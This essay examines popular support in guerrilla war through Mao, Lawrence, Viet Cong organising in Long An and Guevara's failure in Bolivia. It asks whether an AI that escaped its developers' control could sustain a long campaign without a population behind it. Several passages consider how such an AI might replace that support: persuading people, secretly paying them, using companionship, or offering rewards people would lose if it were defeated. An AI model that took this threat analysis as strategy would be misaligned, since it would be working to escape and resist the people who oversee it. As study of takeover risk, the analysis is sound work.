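# Popular support in guerrilla war, and whether an AI could find a substitute for it

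## How guerrillas live off a population

Guerrilla war is fighting by small, mobile irregular units that avoid battle with a stronger army. It is the usual method of an insurgency, an organised, prolonged attempt to overthrow or break away from a government by force and politics. Insurgents start out weaker than the government in almost everything that wins battles, so most follow a protracted strategy, a plan to survive and grow over a long time until the balance of strength turns. Mao Zedong and T. E. Lawrence, who both practised this kind of war, shaped how later soldiers and rebels thought about it. Mao led the Chinese Communists to power in 1949 after more than twenty years of fighting. Lawrence was a British officer who helped direct the Arab Revolt against the Ottoman Empire in the First World War. Both concluded that a weak force lasts only if the people around it help it or at least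 keep quiet about it.

An AI system that turned against its developers and could not win immediately would need time, as guerrillas do, but it would start with no population supporting it. To judge how much that would hold it back, we need to know what a population gives guerrillas and what happens to guerrillas who lack that support.

### The fish and the water

The doctrine's best-known image comes from Mao's *On Guerrilla Warfare*, a Chinese manual for the war against Japan, which compares the people to water and the troops to the fish that live in it. Mao uses the image to answer a common doubt that guerrillas could last long in the enemy's rear. It comes straight after the "Three Rules and Eight Remarks" that soldiers of the Communists' Eighth Route Army had to follow. Among other things, they had to avoid stealing from the people, roll up the bedding they had slept on, put back any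 door they had taken down to sleep on before leaving a house, return what they borrowed and replace what they broke. According to the manual, undisciplined troops turn the people into enemies and then, like fish out of water, cannot live.

Five authors published the Chinese original of the manual on 7 July 1938 under the name of a research association. The military analyst Artemida Fang Yuan identified it in *The Provenance of “Mao’s” On Guerrilla Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). English-language writers have long wrongly dated the manual to 1937 and credited it to Mao alone. Fang Yuan could confirm that Mao wrote only the last chapter. The famous comparison of guerrillas to fish is in the chapter before it, so a colleague may have written it. Mao did share the idea, however. In an essay under his own name, he listed a population that actively supports the Red Army first among six conditions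 for a successful campaign (Castelli, Dossi and Zambernardi, *Lost in transition*, 2021).

*Basic Tactics* (1937), a short handbook that its publishers attribute to Mao, is plainer about what the people were supposed to provide. It lists transport, help for the wounded, intelligence and disruption of the enemy's position. A friendly population also isolates the enemy and gives guerrillas a way to escape or hide if they lose a fight. The handbook therefore says commanders should be reluctant to fight in places where they have not yet organised the inhabitants.

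Mao expected the people to fight as well. *Basic Tactics* opens by observing that a kitchen knife, a hoe or a wooden stool can kill, and that villagers can cut wires and destroy bridges. Later it calls for peasants and militia to spread over the hilltops with flags, gongs and trumpets, yelling and firing odd shots through the night, so that the real troops can attack an exhausted enemy from the flank. Castelli and colleagues think that Western readers largely missed this side of Mao. Stuart Schram, a leading scholar of Mao's writings, took the fish and the water to mean that the army fights on behalf of the masses. Castelli and colleagues reply that Mao wanted an armed people under the party's direction. Communist practice supports their view, since the party organised farmers and workers into part-time Red Guards, who fought under army supervision and kept up their ordinary work between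 fights. If they are right, the population was a good part of the army, and a force without one would lack fighters as well as food and information.

More awkwardly for the doctrine, the same article reports that much of the support Mao's forces received was not freely given. The house rules were real, but peasants were also afraid. Local officials of the Communist New Fourth Army had to deliver fixed quotas of recruits, and some stole one another's recruits to meet them. They timed their drives for winter and spring, when peasants ran short of food and paid work. Where money and family pressure failed, they arrested people temporarily, refused travel papers and closed village markets. The historian Lucien Bianco, whom Castelli and colleagues quote, called what the party got from the peasants "grudging acquiescence".

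### Two per cent

Lawrence thought guerrillas needed less from the population. His 1920 essay *The Evolution of a Revolt* concludes that a rebellion can succeed with 2 per cent of the people active in a striking force and 98 per cent passively sympathetic. By this he meant only that the inhabitants would not betray the rebels' movements to the enemy.

Lawrence estimated that the Turks had perhaps 140,000 square miles to hold and that, against rebels who might appear anywhere, they would need a fortified post of at least twenty men for every four square miles. By those figures, the garrison would need about 700,000 soldiers. The estimate holds only if the inhabitants don't tell the army where the rebels are. An army that has this information can send one column to the right place instead of building posts everywhere.

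Lawrence counted no one to arrive at his 2 and 98 per cent, and he conceded that the war ended before the revolt could prove his thesis. In his 1961 introduction to *Mao Tse-tung on Guerrilla Warfare*, the translator and US Marine officer Samuel Griffith wrote that there is very little hope of destroying a movement once it has survived its first phase and has the sympathetic support of perhaps 15 to 25 per cent of the population. Griffith did not derive his figure from data either. The two are hard to compare because Griffith was referring to sympathisers, while most of the people in Lawrence's figure only had to keep silent. Lawrence's version was still influential. According to Theatrum Belli's *Thomas Edward Lawrence et les principes de l’insurrection*, the Vietnamese commander Vo Nguyen Giap told a French general in 1946 that Lawrence's war memoir was his gospel of combat and never left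 him.

### Recruits, supplies, intelligence, shelter

Leites and Wolf, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US military, gave a tidier account of what rebels need. Their *Rebellion and Authority* (1970) treats an insurgency as a system that turns resources into attacks. Rebels almost always get recruits, information, shelter and food from inside the country. Trained organisers, publicity, equipment and the first money often come from abroad. Leites and Wolf added that the population providing the domestic inputs can be quite small. If food is widened to include all supplies, the four domestic inputs cover nearly all the needs that Mao and Lawrence describe.

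Guerrillas need to avoid heavy losses even when the enemy's are heavier. *Basic Tactics* argues that killing 1,000 of the enemy is not worth losing 800 guerrillas, because men, horses and ammunition are so hard to replace. Lawrence thought the same of the Arab irregulars, among whom a single death spread grief widely. His force kept its energy because it recruited fresh men in every new tribal area. A band that cannot recruit has no way to replace the men it loses to wounds, illness and desertion. It can slow these losses only by fighting less, which helps the government.

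Guerrillas can do more to find their own weapons than any other supply. Griffith called the enemy their principal source of arms and ammunition, and quoted Mao's remark that the Communists had a claim on the arsenals of London, with delivery by the enemy's own transport. Food is harder to secure this way, because fighters need it every day and can't count on regularly capturing convoys. Griffith's introduction gives the classic case of a force that lost its food supply. In 1933 the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, after four failed campaigns against the Communists' base in southern China, moved the peasants out of every village as his troops advanced and built hundreds of blockhouses behind them. For the first time, the Communists had almost no food or information, and their morale sagged. They abandoned the base and marched nearly 6,000 miles to a new one. Losing the peasants contributed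 to their defeat, but there were other causes. Castelli and colleagues note that Chiang had close to a million men, with artillery and aircraft, and that the Communists had just given up their old method of retreat and ambush to defend fixed positions.

The same campaign cut off intelligence. Guerrillas need to know where the army is and keep it from learning where they are. Griffith described a guerrilla area as one where everyone counts as an agent, from boys driving ox carts to storekeepers and priests, while the government's troops move as if on a lighted stage. Nationalist officers complained throughout the first four campaigns that they could learn nothing, as did the Japanese later in China and the French in Indochina and Algeria. Superior information allows a weak force to fight only when the odds favour it. Under the rules of *Basic Tactics*, a unit that does not know the enemy's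 numbers or direction must refuse battle and retreat, so a band with no informants would have to retreat constantly. Even retreat would not protect it for long if the villagers also informed the army of its movements.

Shelter matters most after a defeat. *Violent Politics* (2007), a history of insurgency, describes how beaten attackers run, drop their weapons and hide, and how, if they have prepared the neighbourhood, they can pass for peasants at work in the fields. In a bolder version in *Basic Tactics*, soldiers bury their uniforms, pose as street vendors among the enemy, and dig everything up when the attack begins. Terrain and borders can also provide shelter. Lawrence's camel parties withdrew into a desert that the Turks could not enter. The National Liberation Front (FLN), which fought France for Algerian independence from 1954 to 1962, had sanctuary in Tunisia and Morocco, according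 to a Small Wars Journal article on external support. Without any refuge, a small group may not survive a defeat, because an army can wipe it out in minutes.

In the villages of Mao's China, the same households provided all four of these things. A family that brought the guerrillas rice also saw patrols pass and knew which strangers were not farmers. Such acts are called collaboration, which means anything that helps one side, whatever the motive, including giving food or information or just staying silent.

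### Why a long war is different

Raiders can live on supplies they carry with them. Each of Lawrence's raiders left the coast with forty-five pounds of flour on his saddle, enough food for six weeks, which let the party make a round trip of over a thousand miles. Each rifleman also carried a hundred rounds. Between wells, such a party needed almost nothing from anyone except that they not report it.

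After six weeks the camels were worn thin and needed months at pasture, so Lawrence either called out another tribe or found fresh animals. The flour came from Red Sea ports protected by the British navy, which had earlier supplied the Arab force with food and water on its march up the coast. British gold also held the revolt together, and Sâlahi Sonyel, a historian hostile to the revolt, put the amount at about a million pounds. The most self-contained guerrillas in the literature thus constantly needed new men and animals from the tribes, and depended on the British Empire for nearly everything else.

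Guerrillas may have to keep renewing their supplies and fighters for years. *Paths to Victory* (2013), a RAND study by Christopher Paul and colleagues, covers 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. Their median length was 118 months, just under ten years, which is about eighty-five times as long as one of Lawrence's flour rations lasted. No band can carry that much food, and few of the people who start such a war will still be fit to fight at the end of it.

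Replacing losses would only keep a band alive, and a protracted strategy requires growth. In Griffith's summary of Mao, a revolutionary war passes through three merging phases. The rebels first build bases in remote country and win over the inhabitants, until sympathisers around each base supply it with food, recruits and information. They then attack outposts and weak columns, chiefly to get arms and medicine, and absorb the neighbouring districts. Finally, a large part of the guerrilla force becomes a regular army and fights the enemy in open battle. *On Guerrilla Warfare* states explicitly that guerrilla operations alone cannot decide a war. The population therefore has to supply more than the guerrillas lose, year after year. A long war favours the weaker side only if this happens; otherwise it wears the guerrillas down, and the government only has to wait.

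### Sympathy is not supply

Popular support, in the strict sense, is the population's sympathy for the fighters, whether or not people act on it. Tangible support is what the fighters receive from any source: recruits, money, goods, weapons, intelligence and shelter. Mao and Lawrence treated the two as the same, which was natural in the places where they fought. Paul and colleagues distinguish them because a foreign state or an emigrant community can provide the same things as a friendly rural population.

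Villagers may feed rebels they dislike, or give nothing to rebels they favor because a garrison is nearby. Leites and Wolf built their theory on the fact that people may help rebels they dislike. In their account, people choose sides by weighing harms and benefits, and successful rebels influence that choice by using force selectively, compelling cooperation, and persuading everyone that the government is certain to lose. In *Insurgency and Counterinsurgency* (1965), Wolf had already attacked the prevailing view that popular support is the key to insurgency. The New Fourth Army's recruiting methods fit Leites and Wolf's theory better than they fit Mao's comparison of guerrillas to fish and the people to water.

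Guerrillas can also get help from abroad. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (Byman, Chalk and colleagues, 2001) identifies safe havens, money, political backing and direct military assistance as the most useful forms. States can provide all of them, and emigrant communities have sustained several strong insurgencies. The FLN got money, arms and diplomatic help from Arab countries and the Communist bloc. The doctrine alone doesn't settle whether sympathy or supply is associated with victory, but researchers can test this by comparing many wars statistically.

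Sympathy, unlike goods, can still outlast a bad year. A constituency is a body of people willing to make sacrifices for a side over time. It is a natural constituency if shared interest or identity tied its members to that side before the conflict began. Mao had landless peasants, and Lawrence had Arabs who wanted the Turks gone. Religion can also provide this tie. Byman (2013), in *Fighting Salafi Jihadist Insurgencies*, observed that the cause of jihad gives its fighters "instant friends and resources", along with built-in enemies. Such ties also limit who will support a side. The Mau Mau, who rebelled against the British in Kenya in the 1950s, appealed to one people, the Kikuyu, and had so little help from anywhere else that the historian Andrew Mumford called them perhaps the most isolated insurgents Britain fought after 1945.

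A natural constituency gives guerrillas a head start, but they still have to work to get food and recruits from it. Griffith says guerrilla leaders spend far more time organising and persuading than fighting, and *Basic Tactics* criticises the many who forget the great cause for petty advantage. Some revolutionaries hoped to skip this slow work. Che Guevara, the best known of them, believed that a small armed band could create the conditions for a revolution by starting to fight.

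### An AI with no people of its own

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of its developers and of any government. It resembles an insurgency when it has escaped control, cannot yet defeat the people who want to stop it, and needs months or years to gather strength. Guerrilla doctrine would not apply to a system that could win immediately, or to one that its developers could shut down within the hour.

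A rogue AI would then need versions of the same four resources: people to do physical work, computing power and the money to pay for it, information about its pursuers' plans, and machines whose owners would not report it or switch it off. Mao could draw on landless peasants and the FLN on a nation under foreign rule, but a rogue AI has no class, nation, faith or other group that shared its interests before the conflict began.

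A rogue AI's lack of a constituency might keep it from sustaining a long campaign unless it could find a substitute for popular support. It might persuade people to take its side, arguing at a scale no human agitator could match. It might pay them, perhaps without their knowing who the employer was. Or it might rely on companionship, since many people already treat an AI companion, a chatbot in the role of friend, partner or confidant, as someone worth protecting. Each substitute would have to deliver tangible support, and keep delivering it after the authorities began to arrest helpers and freeze accounts. An AI might also manage without a substitute, either because the doctrine that guerrillas need popular support is out of date, as the American strategist Steven Metz maintains, or because machines could provide much of what guerrillas get from villagers.

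## The Viet Cong in Long An province: a population that supplied a war

Long An is a flat, rice-growing province just south of Saigon, the capital of the former South Vietnam. In the early 1960s communist guerrillas broke the government's hold on the province's villages, although the government had far more money and weapons. Americans and the Saigon government called them the Viet Cong. Their political organisation, the National Liberation Front or "the Front", presented itself as a coalition of all classes and parties when it appeared in December 1960. The political scientist David Elliott writes in *The Origins of the Insurgency in South Vietnam* that the Vietnamese Communist Party secretly controlled it from the beginning.

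Jeffrey Race's *War Comes to Long An* (1972) is the classic account of how the province fell. Race served in Vietnam as a US Army officer from 1965 to 1967, then returned as a civilian to find out what had happened. He interviewed people on both sides and translated captured communist documents. Race later said that he got one important batch of papers after a short, friendly talk with Nguyen Ngoc Loan, the general who was later filmed shooting a Viet Cong prisoner. RAND researchers also questioned prisoners and defectors, many of them from the neighbouring province of Dinh Tuong, which the Viet Cong called My Tho. Many of these witnesses described something more complicated than rule by terror, though they had good reason to tell their captors that the Viet Cong ruled that way.

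### The first man in Ai Ngai

The conflict in the South grew out of the war that the communist-led Viet Minh fought against the French until 1954. The Viet Minh had given land to peasants in areas it held. The peace agreement required its soldiers in the South to disband or move north. Tens of thousands of its people left, and many more stayed with orders to avoid violence. President Ngo Dinh Diem's government hunted them, and in 1959 its Law 10/59 set up mobile military courts that could summarily execute Party members and supporters. A farmer in Dinh Tuong later said that the decree had revived the movement. Elliott accepts that repression made people angry and afraid, but he adds that anger does not explain why they joined a fight that could kill them, and that no insurgency lasts without some means of mobilising support.

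Race tried to fill that gap in a later essay, *Toward an Exchange Theory of Revolution* (1974). His example is Ai Ngai, a hamlet in Long An. In 1958 a Party member from outside the village approached a poor farmer named Nguyen Van Cu and offered him land if he would help drive out the government. Cu agreed, and together they made the same offer to several men from other hamlets. In 1960 these men expelled the government from Ai Ngai. Within two years the hamlet had about 70 active participants, far more than the government had ever motivated, and many of them had made no private deal like Cu's.

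It is hard to explain why anyone acted first. If the movement won, every poor family would benefit, including those who had stayed at home, but the first to act risked execution. Race argued that the movement began with rewards that depended on what each person did. Land worked as such a reward because the Party could promise a field to one man at a time, which it could not do with a school or a fairer tax. Protection was another, and between 1955 and 1957 the movement rebuilt itself to a considerable extent around people who needed to hide, chiefly former Viet Minh and young men avoiding the new national draft.

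Later recruits were easier to recruit than the first ones. Once people in Ai Ngai expected their neighbours to do their share, they helped because the hamlet approved of those who did. Race thought the government's best chance to stop a movement came before this point, when it could still remove the organiser or the grievance. Afterwards, the survivors could rebuild the organisation from memory, as they did in the late 1950s.

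In his notation, A1 is what person A has without cooperating and A2 is what A would have by cooperating, counting land, income, power and status. B1 and B2 are the same for person B. Both have a reason to cooperate if A2 > A1 and B2 > B1. The movement's power is the effort its members would make to keep those gains, or (A2 − A1) + (B2 − B1) and so on for every member. Because the sum measures how much people gain by cooperating, those who own almost nothing can still build a powerful organisation if acting together would leave each of them better off.

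The Party had organised in Long An before, however, and peasants remembered the land it had given them. Race himself said that old ties of clan, religion or politics make organising easier, and he called a population of unconnected individuals the "worst case".

### What a family paid for its land

The defectors whom Race interviewed agreed that land reform affected local attitudes more quickly and deeply than anything else the Party did. The Party reduced rents, interest and the charges for hiring tools and animals. It also confiscated absentee landlords' fields and gave them to landless and poor peasants. Its treatment of other landlords depended on their politics. It aimed to destroy those who took part in the government, let those who took neither side keep their land for the time being, and allowed "patriotic" landlords to go on collecting limited rents.

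Chan, one of the defectors Race interviewed for *War Comes to Long An*, described what the Party wanted in return for land. Its cadres (organisers and officials) told peasants that they could keep their land only by fighting the imperialists, and that fighting meant sending a son to the army and paying taxes. For the first few years, a family with new land paid no rent or interest and kept its whole harvest. The Party demanded more as the war grew. Chan said that taxes to the Party were sometimes five or seven times those to the government, and that families paid because they remembered how harshly their parents had lived without land. The multiple is one man's estimate, and it may overstate the burden felt by a former tenant, who would have compared the tax with the rent he no longer owed.

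The Party never promised peasants the land permanently. It spoke of letting them keep it for ten years, fifteen years, or perhaps a lifetime, because it planned to create collective farms and industrial areas after victory. In the North, peasants who thought they owned their fields had refused to give them back. Southern peasants believed the land was theirs whatever the cadres told them, and Chan expected them to resist if the Party won and tried to take it.

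In My Tho most of the Front's revenue came from an income tax. The historian David Hunt, who plainly sympathises with the Front, describes the system in *The Mechanics of a Protracted War*. Cadres had to master tables that matched each villager's payment to his income, along with rules for exemptions, families in distress and earnings from trade. Popular support made villagers harder to tax, at least in the short run. One defector found that the tax was easier to collect where the Front was weak, because people there were afraid of the cadres. In areas the Front had held for longer, villagers protested if someone classified their fields unfairly.

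### Meetings, recruits and warnings

Each new policy passed down a chain of meetings. Village representatives spent six or seven hours a day at district sessions, taking notes and raising objections. They then went home and debated the policy with local Party members, then with the most active villagers, and finally with everyone else. One witness told RAND that cadres could gather 3,000 or 4,000 people at two hours' notice. Hunt treats these meetings as the start of village self-government. Some participants disliked them, and one complained that the cadres "kept on jamming things into my head".

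Civilian organisations in the hamlets also did much to supply the fighters. According to *Insurgent Organization and Operations*, a study of Dinh Tuong between 1964 and 1966, they provided intelligence, reconnaissance, labour and food, and Viet Cong units fought at times and places they chose. Most recruits, and the other three resources that guerrillas need, thus came through the same local committees and associations.

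*Viet Cong Recruitment* (Donnell, 1967) draws on 261 interviews with prisoners and defectors to study how men joined between 1961 and 1964. Recruiters in those years could be patient and selective. They preferred persuasion to threats or force, though the persuasion often included subtle pressure. They looked above all for young people from poor and middle-peasant families, as a witness explains in *A Vanguard of Poor Peasants*, another of Hunt's studies of My Tho.

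These recruits could expect a career in the Party. A poor peasant could rise from the village to the district and, in principle, to the Central Committee. On the government side, a village chief could rise no higher than head of a canton, a small group of villages. The government's army took officers only from men with the baccalauréat, a school diploma beyond the reach of most rural families. Race thought this difference in prospects mattered even apart from class, because the Party asked its local people to take greater risks and gave them more authority in exchange.

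By the end of 1963 the government had lost much of the province. It had been moving villagers into fortified settlements, called strategic hamlets, to separate them from the guerrillas. It reported 219 of these as complete in Long An, but an unnamed American visitor found in December that at most 35 could serve that purpose, and nine of those were parts of towns. The Viet Cong had badly damaged 167, only five of which still had any armed militia. These figures come from the State Department's *Report on the Situation in Long An Province*, which the US ambassador handed to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in Saigon. They are better evidence of the government's failure than of Viet Cong control, since guerrillas could wreck a settlement without governing it. In December 1966 officials in Can Giuoc, one of the province's districts, still listed only 15 of 183 hamlets as secure. They were about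 to add three more, but American advisers doubted that even the new ones were secure.

### Offers the government would not make

Race concluded that the Party had won Long An through its social policies by 1965, before American forces entered the province. *War Comes to Long An, the Classic We Hardly Know?* (Montesano, 2011) sets out his argument. The government followed what Race called a reinforcement strategy, strengthening the existing distribution of wealth, power and status and trying to protect it with police and soldiers. The Party followed a preemptive strategy, in which it worked out how much of the population it needed beyond its natural followers and designed policies to win those people over.

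The policies all offered what Race called contingent incentives, which are rewards that a person receives only by behaving in a certain way and keeps only as long as the organisation that gave them survives. A farmer on redistributed land knew that the landlord would return if the government did, so he had his own reason to help keep the government out.

Saigon could have competed with the Party for support. Its land programme distributed land far less broadly than the Party's, but nothing prevented the government from promoting poor villagers or giving village officials real authority. Race thought the government's leaders refused exchanges that were clearly in their own interest because of prior beliefs about what was right. This is plausible for officials from the landowning and educated classes, but it is also convenient for his theory, since it can explain any bargain a government fails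 to make. Montesano, who greatly admires Race's book, acknowledges that political scientists have never properly tested its propositions elsewhere.

### Was it only self-interest?

Samuel Popkin's *The Rational Peasant* (1979) describes the same countryside as less communal. Popkin was arguing against the political scientist James Scott and others, who held that peasants share moral expectations about a fair living and may rebel when landlords or the state violate them. In Popkin's account, a peasant treats joining a movement as an investment, weighing what he must give up against what he will get. Groups form when a "political entrepreneur", an organiser whom peasants consider capable and honest, can persuade them that he will keep his promises. Moral codes and visions of the future help the organiser attract support, but they do not replace the personal return.

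Much of the evidence from Long An fits Popkin's argument well. Cu wanted a field, and draft evaders wanted somewhere to hide. The Party gave people land first and asked for their sons later, as a shrewd entrepreneur would. People also left mostly for private reasons. In *Inducements and Deterrents to Defection*, Goure (1968) ranked the reasons that 125 Viet Cong defectors gave. Personal hardship came first, followed by fear of being killed and their families' poverty. The feeling that they had gained nothing from their service came sixth. But defectors are a poor sample of the people who stayed, because they are the ones who found the burden too great.

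Race is closer to Popkin than the usual contrast between them implies. He also started with individuals, and he adapted the contingent incentive from Mancur Olson, the economist who showed why people often fail to act on a common interest. Race and Popkin disagree about what happens once the first bargains are in place. Popkin returns to the organiser, which Montesano dismisses as a great-man theory introduced in the last ten pages. For Race, the group itself begins to provide incentives, by respecting those who contribute and disapproving of those who don't.

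Popkin could reply that a neighbour's respect is one more personal benefit. That would explain the later volunteers of Ai Ngai, but it weakens his case, because neighbours respect a man for helping the guerrillas only if they think the guerrillas are good for the hamlet. The private reward therefore depends on a shared belief. Party members are even harder to explain by what they gained. Recruiters told one of them that benefits would come "only much later". Another, a tailor, had hoped for material advantages and important missions, but was on call day and night while his family grew poorer. He later complained, as Popkin would predict, yet the Party kept enough members like him to run a war. The evidence favours Race's combination, in which individual benefits started the movement and a shared stake allowed it to grow.

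### Killing and compulsion

The Viet Cong made all this possible by murdering officials in the countryside and attacking isolated posts, which left many hamlets with no government to obey. In a 1960 despatch to the State Department, the US ambassador, Elbridge Durbrow, reported that the monthly rate of assassinations across South Vietnam had risen substantially from September 1959. The killing and kidnapping continued after the Front had grown strong. In late 1966 guerrillas in Can Giuoc abducted two newly elected hamlet chiefs and their families.

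Villagers understood that a request from armed men carried a threat. At Hoa Phu, a strategic hamlet less than four kilometres from the provincial capital, a small group of Viet Cong "asked" people to pull down their houses and cut up the fence. A government platoon was within pistol range, behind its moat and barbed wire, and apparently did nothing. Only three or four of some 130 families remained, and they believed they were there with the Viet Cong's permission.

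When Race asked Chan how much of the help was forced, Chan said it depended on class. Poor peasants had gained land and the standing to sit with village notables, and they supported the Party willingly. Middle and rich peasants often disliked it because it stopped them from lending at the old rates and accused them of exploitation if they hired labourers. They kept quiet because opposing the Party meant moving to a government area, and most could not afford to live in Saigon. They collaborated passively, which Lawrence had thought was enough from nearly everyone.

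Even among the poor, fear probably came before trust. A defector from My Tho recalled that people at first flattered the cadres and served them tea, but from 1963 argued with them, sometimes insulted them, and only asked whether they wanted tea. Robert Sansom, a former National Security Council official who surveyed two villages in the province, concluded that land reform generally rested less on terror than on implied force backed by the "general will".

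Race answered people who attributed everything to coercion by asking who coerces the coercers, a question The New York Review of Books (1972) repeated. Somebody had to join willingly before anyone could be threatened. Terror therefore can't be the complete explanation, but a committed minority can still compel a large majority, so we can't infer from this how many people were willing. The best evidence on that is Chan's division by class, together with the difficulty of running a graded tax and daily meetings among people who would all have preferred the government.

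### After 1965

The bargain became worse for villagers once the United States entered the war in force. Hunt writes that the Front had to postpone its social reforms, and that American and South Vietnamese bombs and shells destroyed schools and medical stations it had recently built. Many families fled the fighting for government-held towns and roadsides. The Front lost taxpayers, possible recruits and people who could keep watch for it, and the remaining households had to carry more of the burden. Chan had already described taxes rising as the war intensified.

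Recruitment also changed. Donnell limited his findings to the years up to 1964, when the Viet Cong could still be selective. They also conscripted men, and RAND analysts interviewed enough of these "VC draftees" to compare them with people who had volunteered under Diem, whose rule ended in 1963. Meanwhile the North sent more soldiers, including about 50,000 regular troops down the Ho Chi Minh Trail in 1965 alone, by Elliott's figure. Saigon fell in 1975 to a conventional offensive with tanks.

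Long An therefore supports the doctrine for the part of a war that Mao assigned to guerrillas. The movement began with very little, but the population supplied it, and it grew until it had displaced a richer government across much of the province. By then it was strong enough to survive years in which it had less to offer the population. The case doesn't show that such a population could have defeated the American and South Vietnamese armies by itself, and the North did not rely on it to do so.

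It also makes the idea of a constituency more exact. The movement's constituency was the people who expected to be better off if the guerrillas won and to suffer if they lost. Long An's poor peasants had reasons to favour the Viet Cong before 1960, but few acted on them until the Party gave them something they would lose if it were defeated. If the Party had given families land they could keep under any government, they might have been grateful but stayed at home. The rich peasants also paid their taxes and kept silent, but they had no such stake and would have been content to see the government return. A rogue AI would begin without the peasants' old grievances or their memory of the Viet Minh to draw on. It could still try to copy the Party's method if it found something that people valued and that would disappear with its defeat.

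## Guevara in Bolivia: a guerrilla band without peasant support

In Long An the Party organised villagers first and fought later. Ernesto "Che" Guevara, an Argentine doctor who had helped Fidel Castro take power in Cuba in 1959, thought a small armed band could start by fighting and win supporters while it fought. In November 1966 he set up a camp in south-eastern Bolivia to prove it. Eleven months later Bolivian soldiers captured and shot him.

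### The foco

Guevara's *Guerrilla Warfare* (1961) draws three lessons from Cuba: popular forces can beat an army, the countryside is the place to fight, and revolutionaries need not wait for all the conditions for revolution, because an insurrection can create them. The last lesson became known as the foco theory, from the Spanish for a focus or nucleus. It holds that when a few dozen fighters begin attacking, people will rally to them, and the band will grow until it can face the army in open battle.

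In the same book, Guevara calls the full help of the local people "an indispensable condition". He observed that bandits often have courage, discipline and knowledge of the ground, but the police always destroy them because nobody supports them. In a later essay he wrote that guerrilla war without the population's support leads to "inevitable disaster". The two ideas are compatible only if support arrives quickly, because a band needs food and the silence of local people from its first week. Guevara expected support to come in stages. Peasants would first agree not to mention what they saw, then the more loyal would carry goods and act as guides, and finally whole workplaces would strike.

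Guevara also set a "necessary minimum" for starting a guerrilla war, which was that people must already see that peaceful politics is useless. He concluded that guerrillas could not start a war against a government that had come to power through some kind of vote, even a fraudulent one, and kept up an appearance of legality. He added that peasants fight above all for land. Bolivia fit both points poorly. Its president, General René Barrientos, had seized power in a coup in 1964 but won an election in 1966, and most of the peasants around Guevara's camp owned their farms.

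### Victories without recruits

In the November 1966 summary in his field diary, *El Diario del Che Guevara en Bolivia* (2021 edition), Guevara recorded that he had a dozen fighters and wanted at least 20 Bolivians before he began operations. The band eventually reached about 50, including 17 Cubans and 29 Bolivians, according to *Che In Bolivia* (Lamberg, 1970). Most of the Bolivians were unemployed miners, and others were students or taxi drivers. About a third of the Bolivians deserted or helped the authorities after capture. According to Lamberg, the force that fought from April included no peasants.

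The fighting began well for the guerrillas. On 23 March 1967 they ambushed an army patrol, killing seven soldiers and taking 14 prisoners, 16 rifles and three mortars. Two ambushes on 10 April killed about ten more soldiers. A chronology in *The Death of Che Guevara* (Kornbluh, 1997) puts the army's dead at 30 between March and August. Newspapers around the world reported on the campaign, and some said Guevara had 400 men. If fighting creates support, recruits should have come during these months.

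No peasants joined Guevara's band in Bolivia. His summary for April records no new recruits. In May he thought the peasants were losing their fear and beginning to admire the guerrillas, but none had joined. In June he wrote that the band's legend was growing like foam, but he also described a "vicious circle" in which he had to operate permanently in populated country to recruit peasants, and needed more men to do that. In August he had still recruited nobody, which he found understandable given how little contact the band had with peasants.

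A rogue AI might escape this circle, because it could talk to many people without first holding territory. But the people who heard about Guevara on the radio did not join him either, so reaching people would not be enough.

Without recruits, the band could not replace the men it lost. Guevara had 25 men with him in May and 24 in June, when he wrote that every loss was a serious defeat, even if the army did not know it. By the end of September he had 16.

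### Food, informers and a broken supply line

The guerrillas went hungry before they fought anyone. On a training march in February and March, they lived on palm hearts, parrots, monkeys and hawks, and finally ate a horse. Two men drowned in the rivers. Their first ambush succeeded, but Guevara noted that they had captured weapons and no food. In early May they had only soup made from lard, and he nearly fainted on the march. Men stole tins of milk from the common store.

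The guerrillas ate well whenever they reached a farm, and they usually paid, but buying food gave away their position. On 22 April they lingered near a road, partly because someone had promised them bread, and soldiers surprised them. A month later they sent a sawmill manager to town for supplies and kept his son as a hostage, but the army arrested the father and he confessed everything.

Information mostly went to the army. When the band entered one district in April, a farmer's son and a labourer reported it for a reward, and the news reached the nearest garrison town the same night. The guerrillas began detaining everyone they met on the road. Guevara hoped that "planned terror" would make most peasants neutral and that support would come later, although he had earlier written that popular support was what distinguished guerrillas from bandits. The army also used fear, arresting the peasants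 who had helped him along the Masicuri river. By June, Guevara thought the army was turning whole communities into informers.

A few people did help. In June a young peasant named Paulino warned the guerrillas that three visiting pig traders were really a police officer and two companions on a spying mission. He had heard this from his girlfriend, the local mayor's daughter. He also agreed to carry messages to the city of Cochabamba. Guerrillas everywhere are supposed to get intelligence from local people in this way, but Guevara recorded very few such cases.

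Guevara had planned to draw supplies from the cities. His instructions of January 1967, printed in his book *The Bolivian Diary* (2005), describe a secret network with separate heads for supplies, transport, information, money, sabotage and sympathisers. Grocery shops and trucking firms would serve as cover. Goods would travel from cities to towns, then to villages or peasant houses, where the guerrillas would collect them. He expected progress to take years.

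Lamberg counts at most 15 people in the network. Its main organiser, Tamara Bunke, was visiting the camp when the fighting started in March and could not leave. The French writer Régis Debray and the Argentine artist Ciro Bustos, both of whom Guevara wanted to send abroad for help, were also visiting, and the army caught them in April. By the end of May Guevara had no contact with Cuba, the capital La Paz, or his own rearguard. He had left the rearguard in April, expecting to be away for a few days, but the two groups never met again. Even a larger network would have had no friendly peasant houses where it could deliver the goods.

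### Why people stayed away

A revolution in 1952 had given all adults in Bolivia the vote, nationalized the big tin mines and brought extensive land reform. Many peasants in Guevara's zone had owned their farms for even longer, under a regional reform that Lamberg dates to 1878, and the nearby oil industry employed people who could not live off the land. Barrientos courted the peasant unions. In June 1967 he convened a national peasant congress, which called the guerrillas an "anti-national" force and promised to help the army.

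In Long An, the Party had offered families land that they would keep only if it won. Guevara could offer nothing comparable to people who already had land, and his band could not protect anyone who helped it because it moved on every night. However, Lamberg probably overstates how contented the countryside was. In his first week, Guevara met young labourers who hated their employer and struck him as ideal recruits. He later met a poor farmer who said his rich brother exploited him. Guevara lent the farmer money to fatten pigs and remarked that the man had capitalist ambitions. The guerrillas never stayed long enough to organise anyone around such grievances.

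The guerrillas also struggled to talk to people. They had taken lessons in Quechua, a language of the highlands, but many people they met spoke Guaraní. In one Guaraní village, Guevara could not tell whether the inhabitants really knew little Spanish or were pretending. In another settlement, he pulled teeth for two days and enjoyed his fame as a dentist, but he wrote that its people were like little animals who had to be hunted before one could speak to them.

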